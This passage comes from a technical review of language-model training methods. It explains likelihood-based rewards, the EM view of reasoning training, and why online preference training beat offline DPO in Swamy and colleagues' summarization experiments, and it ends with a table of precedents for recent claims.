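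The connection is still useful because it explains related methods that don't sample the answer. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) studies rewards based on the probability that the model assigns to a known reference answer after its own reasoning. If the reward is that probability, as in VeriFree, the expected reward is p. This reward is the usual right-or-wrong score averaged over the answers the model might give, so it has the same objective but less noise. It also has the same weakness, because if the model gives the reference answer almost no probability, every weight is close to zero and the model learns almost nothing.

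Using the logarithm of the probability as the reward gives a gradient with two parts:

average over z of [ log π(a* | x, z) × ∇ log π(z | x) + ∇ log π(a* | x, z) ]

The first part is REINFORCE on the reasoning. The second is fine-tuning on the reference answer with a weight of 1, so the model can learn an answer it would never have sampled.

This objective is the lower bound from expectation-maximization without the E-step, because the reasoning is sampled from the current policy and not from the distribution given a correct answer. The bound can be far below log p, where p is the probability of success. Suppose the model uses two lines of reasoning equally often, and one leads to the correct answer with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.001. Then p is 0.45 and log p is −0.80, but the average log reward is −3.51. The log reward therefore penalizes a single line of reasoning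 that rarely succeeds far more than log p does. With an E-step, 99.9% of the training texts would follow the first line, so the second would hardly matter.

### If everything is likelihood, why does reinforcement learning help?

Given these equivalences, Swamy and colleagues (2026) ask in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* why anyone would fit a reward model and then use reinforcement learning when people's choices are the only data and DPO can fit the policy to them directly. The two-step method can't add information about what people prefer, because the reward model is trained only on those choices and the policy's own samples contain no new human judgments.

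Swamy and colleagues prove that the two routes give the same policies under idealized conditions. Suppose the reward model can represent exactly the rewards of the form log π(y | x), where π is a policy in the model's family. Fitting this reward model to the choices gives r = log π̂, where π̂ is the policy that direct fitting would find. Maximizing that reward plus entropy at temperature 1 then gives a policy proportional to exp(r), which is π̂. The same holds with a reference policy if the family also contains the best unrestricted solutions.

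They prove a related result for SPIN, a method that treats a demonstration as the preferred response and the model's own sample as the rejected one. The linear version of SPIN has the same average update as fine-tuning, because the rejected samples' contribution averages to zero, as a baseline's does. If the demonstration is C and the model samples A, the SPIN step is (−1, 0, +1) and the fine-tuning step is (−0.6, −0.3, +0.9), but the two are equal when averaged over the model's samples.

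In practice, the two routes to learning from preferences give different results. Swamy and colleagues trained small language models to summarize posts by both routes, with the DPO loss, the same human choices and the same fine-tuned starting model. In the online version, the model wrote 25 summaries per post, and the ones a reward model scored highest and lowest became a training pair. The table shows how often GPT-4o judged the model's summary better than one written by a person.

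| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | – |
| Online DPO from the fine-tuned model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO from the offline DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

They tested several explanations. Nearly tripling the number of prompts made almost no difference, which counts against the idea that extra samples help by making the optimization easier. Online training still improved the offline model when all the data came from one policy, which suggests that the gap isn't due to reward models benefiting from more varied data. Better regularization towards the reference policy may contribute, though both routes used the same regularizer. Reward models that give a single score to the whole response predicted held-out choices better than DPO's implicit rewards,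 but this result didn't explain why.

Their preferred answer is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a neural network can learn the judge from fewer examples. Reinforcement learning then considers only policies that are optimal for some simple judge, while direct fitting has to search all policies. Ng and Russell made a similar argument in 2000 for learning a reward from demonstrations instead of copying the actions.

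Some of the evidence is direct. When a 6.9-billion-parameter model wrote several summaries and a reward model picked one, a much smaller reward model did about as well as one of equal size. Swamy and colleagues also predicted that the advantage would vanish when judging is as hard as writing, and tested this in two ways:

- For two-word summaries, online training raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%.
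- When the reward was word overlap with a hidden reference summary, online training changed the score from 0.354 to 0.352. A second offline pass raised it to 0.358.

Both results match the prediction, but both have other possible explanations. Shortening the output to two words leaves less room for improvement of any kind. A reward that depends on an unseen text is hard to learn accurately, so inaccurate feedback may have held back the online model, regardless of whether judging is easier than writing. The experiments also cover only small models and one kind of task.

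The puzzle arises only when the reward model learns from the same data that the policy could have fitted directly, which is a narrower case than the title suggests. A program that checks mathematical answers supplies new information every time it grades a response, so it is unsurprising when reinforcement learning with such a program beats a fit to old demonstrations.

### Precedents for the recent claims

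The table lists the earliest source found for each claim. A precedent for the mathematics doesn't mean anyone had tried the method on language models.

| Recent claim or method | Earliest source found | New content |
|---|---|---|
| One formula covers fine-tuning and policy gradient (DeepSeekMath, Lv and colleagues) | Williams (1992) for weighted score functions; Tan and colleagues (2018) for a common objective | Entries for DPO, PPO and GRPO; separate tests of data source and weights |
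| Fine-tuning on curated data maximizes a lower bound on reward (Qin and Springenberg) | Dayan and Hinton (1997), with a tighter bound | Application to curated data for language models |
| Importance weights tighten the bound (iw-SFT) | Le Roux (2016) | Limits on the ratios; results on language models |
| Fine-tuning is a policy gradient with weight 1/π (Wu and colleagues) | Guu and colleagues (2017) for the underlying difference between p and log p | The explicit inverse-probability form |
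| Confidence-weighted imitation (DFT) | Sasaki and Yamashina (2020) | Weights from the model in training, applied token by token |
| A limit on each fine-tuning update (Zhu and colleagues) | PPO (2017) for the clipped ratio | Use on fixed demonstrations; better retention of other skills |
| Reasoning training is expectation-maximization | Dayan and Hinton (1997); Guu and colleagues (2017) for hidden programs | Written reasoning as the hidden variable |
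| Reinforcement learning helps because judging is simpler than writing (Swamy and colleagues) | Ng and Russell (2000), for rewards and policies in control | Equivalence theorems for preference training; tests in which the advantage disappears |
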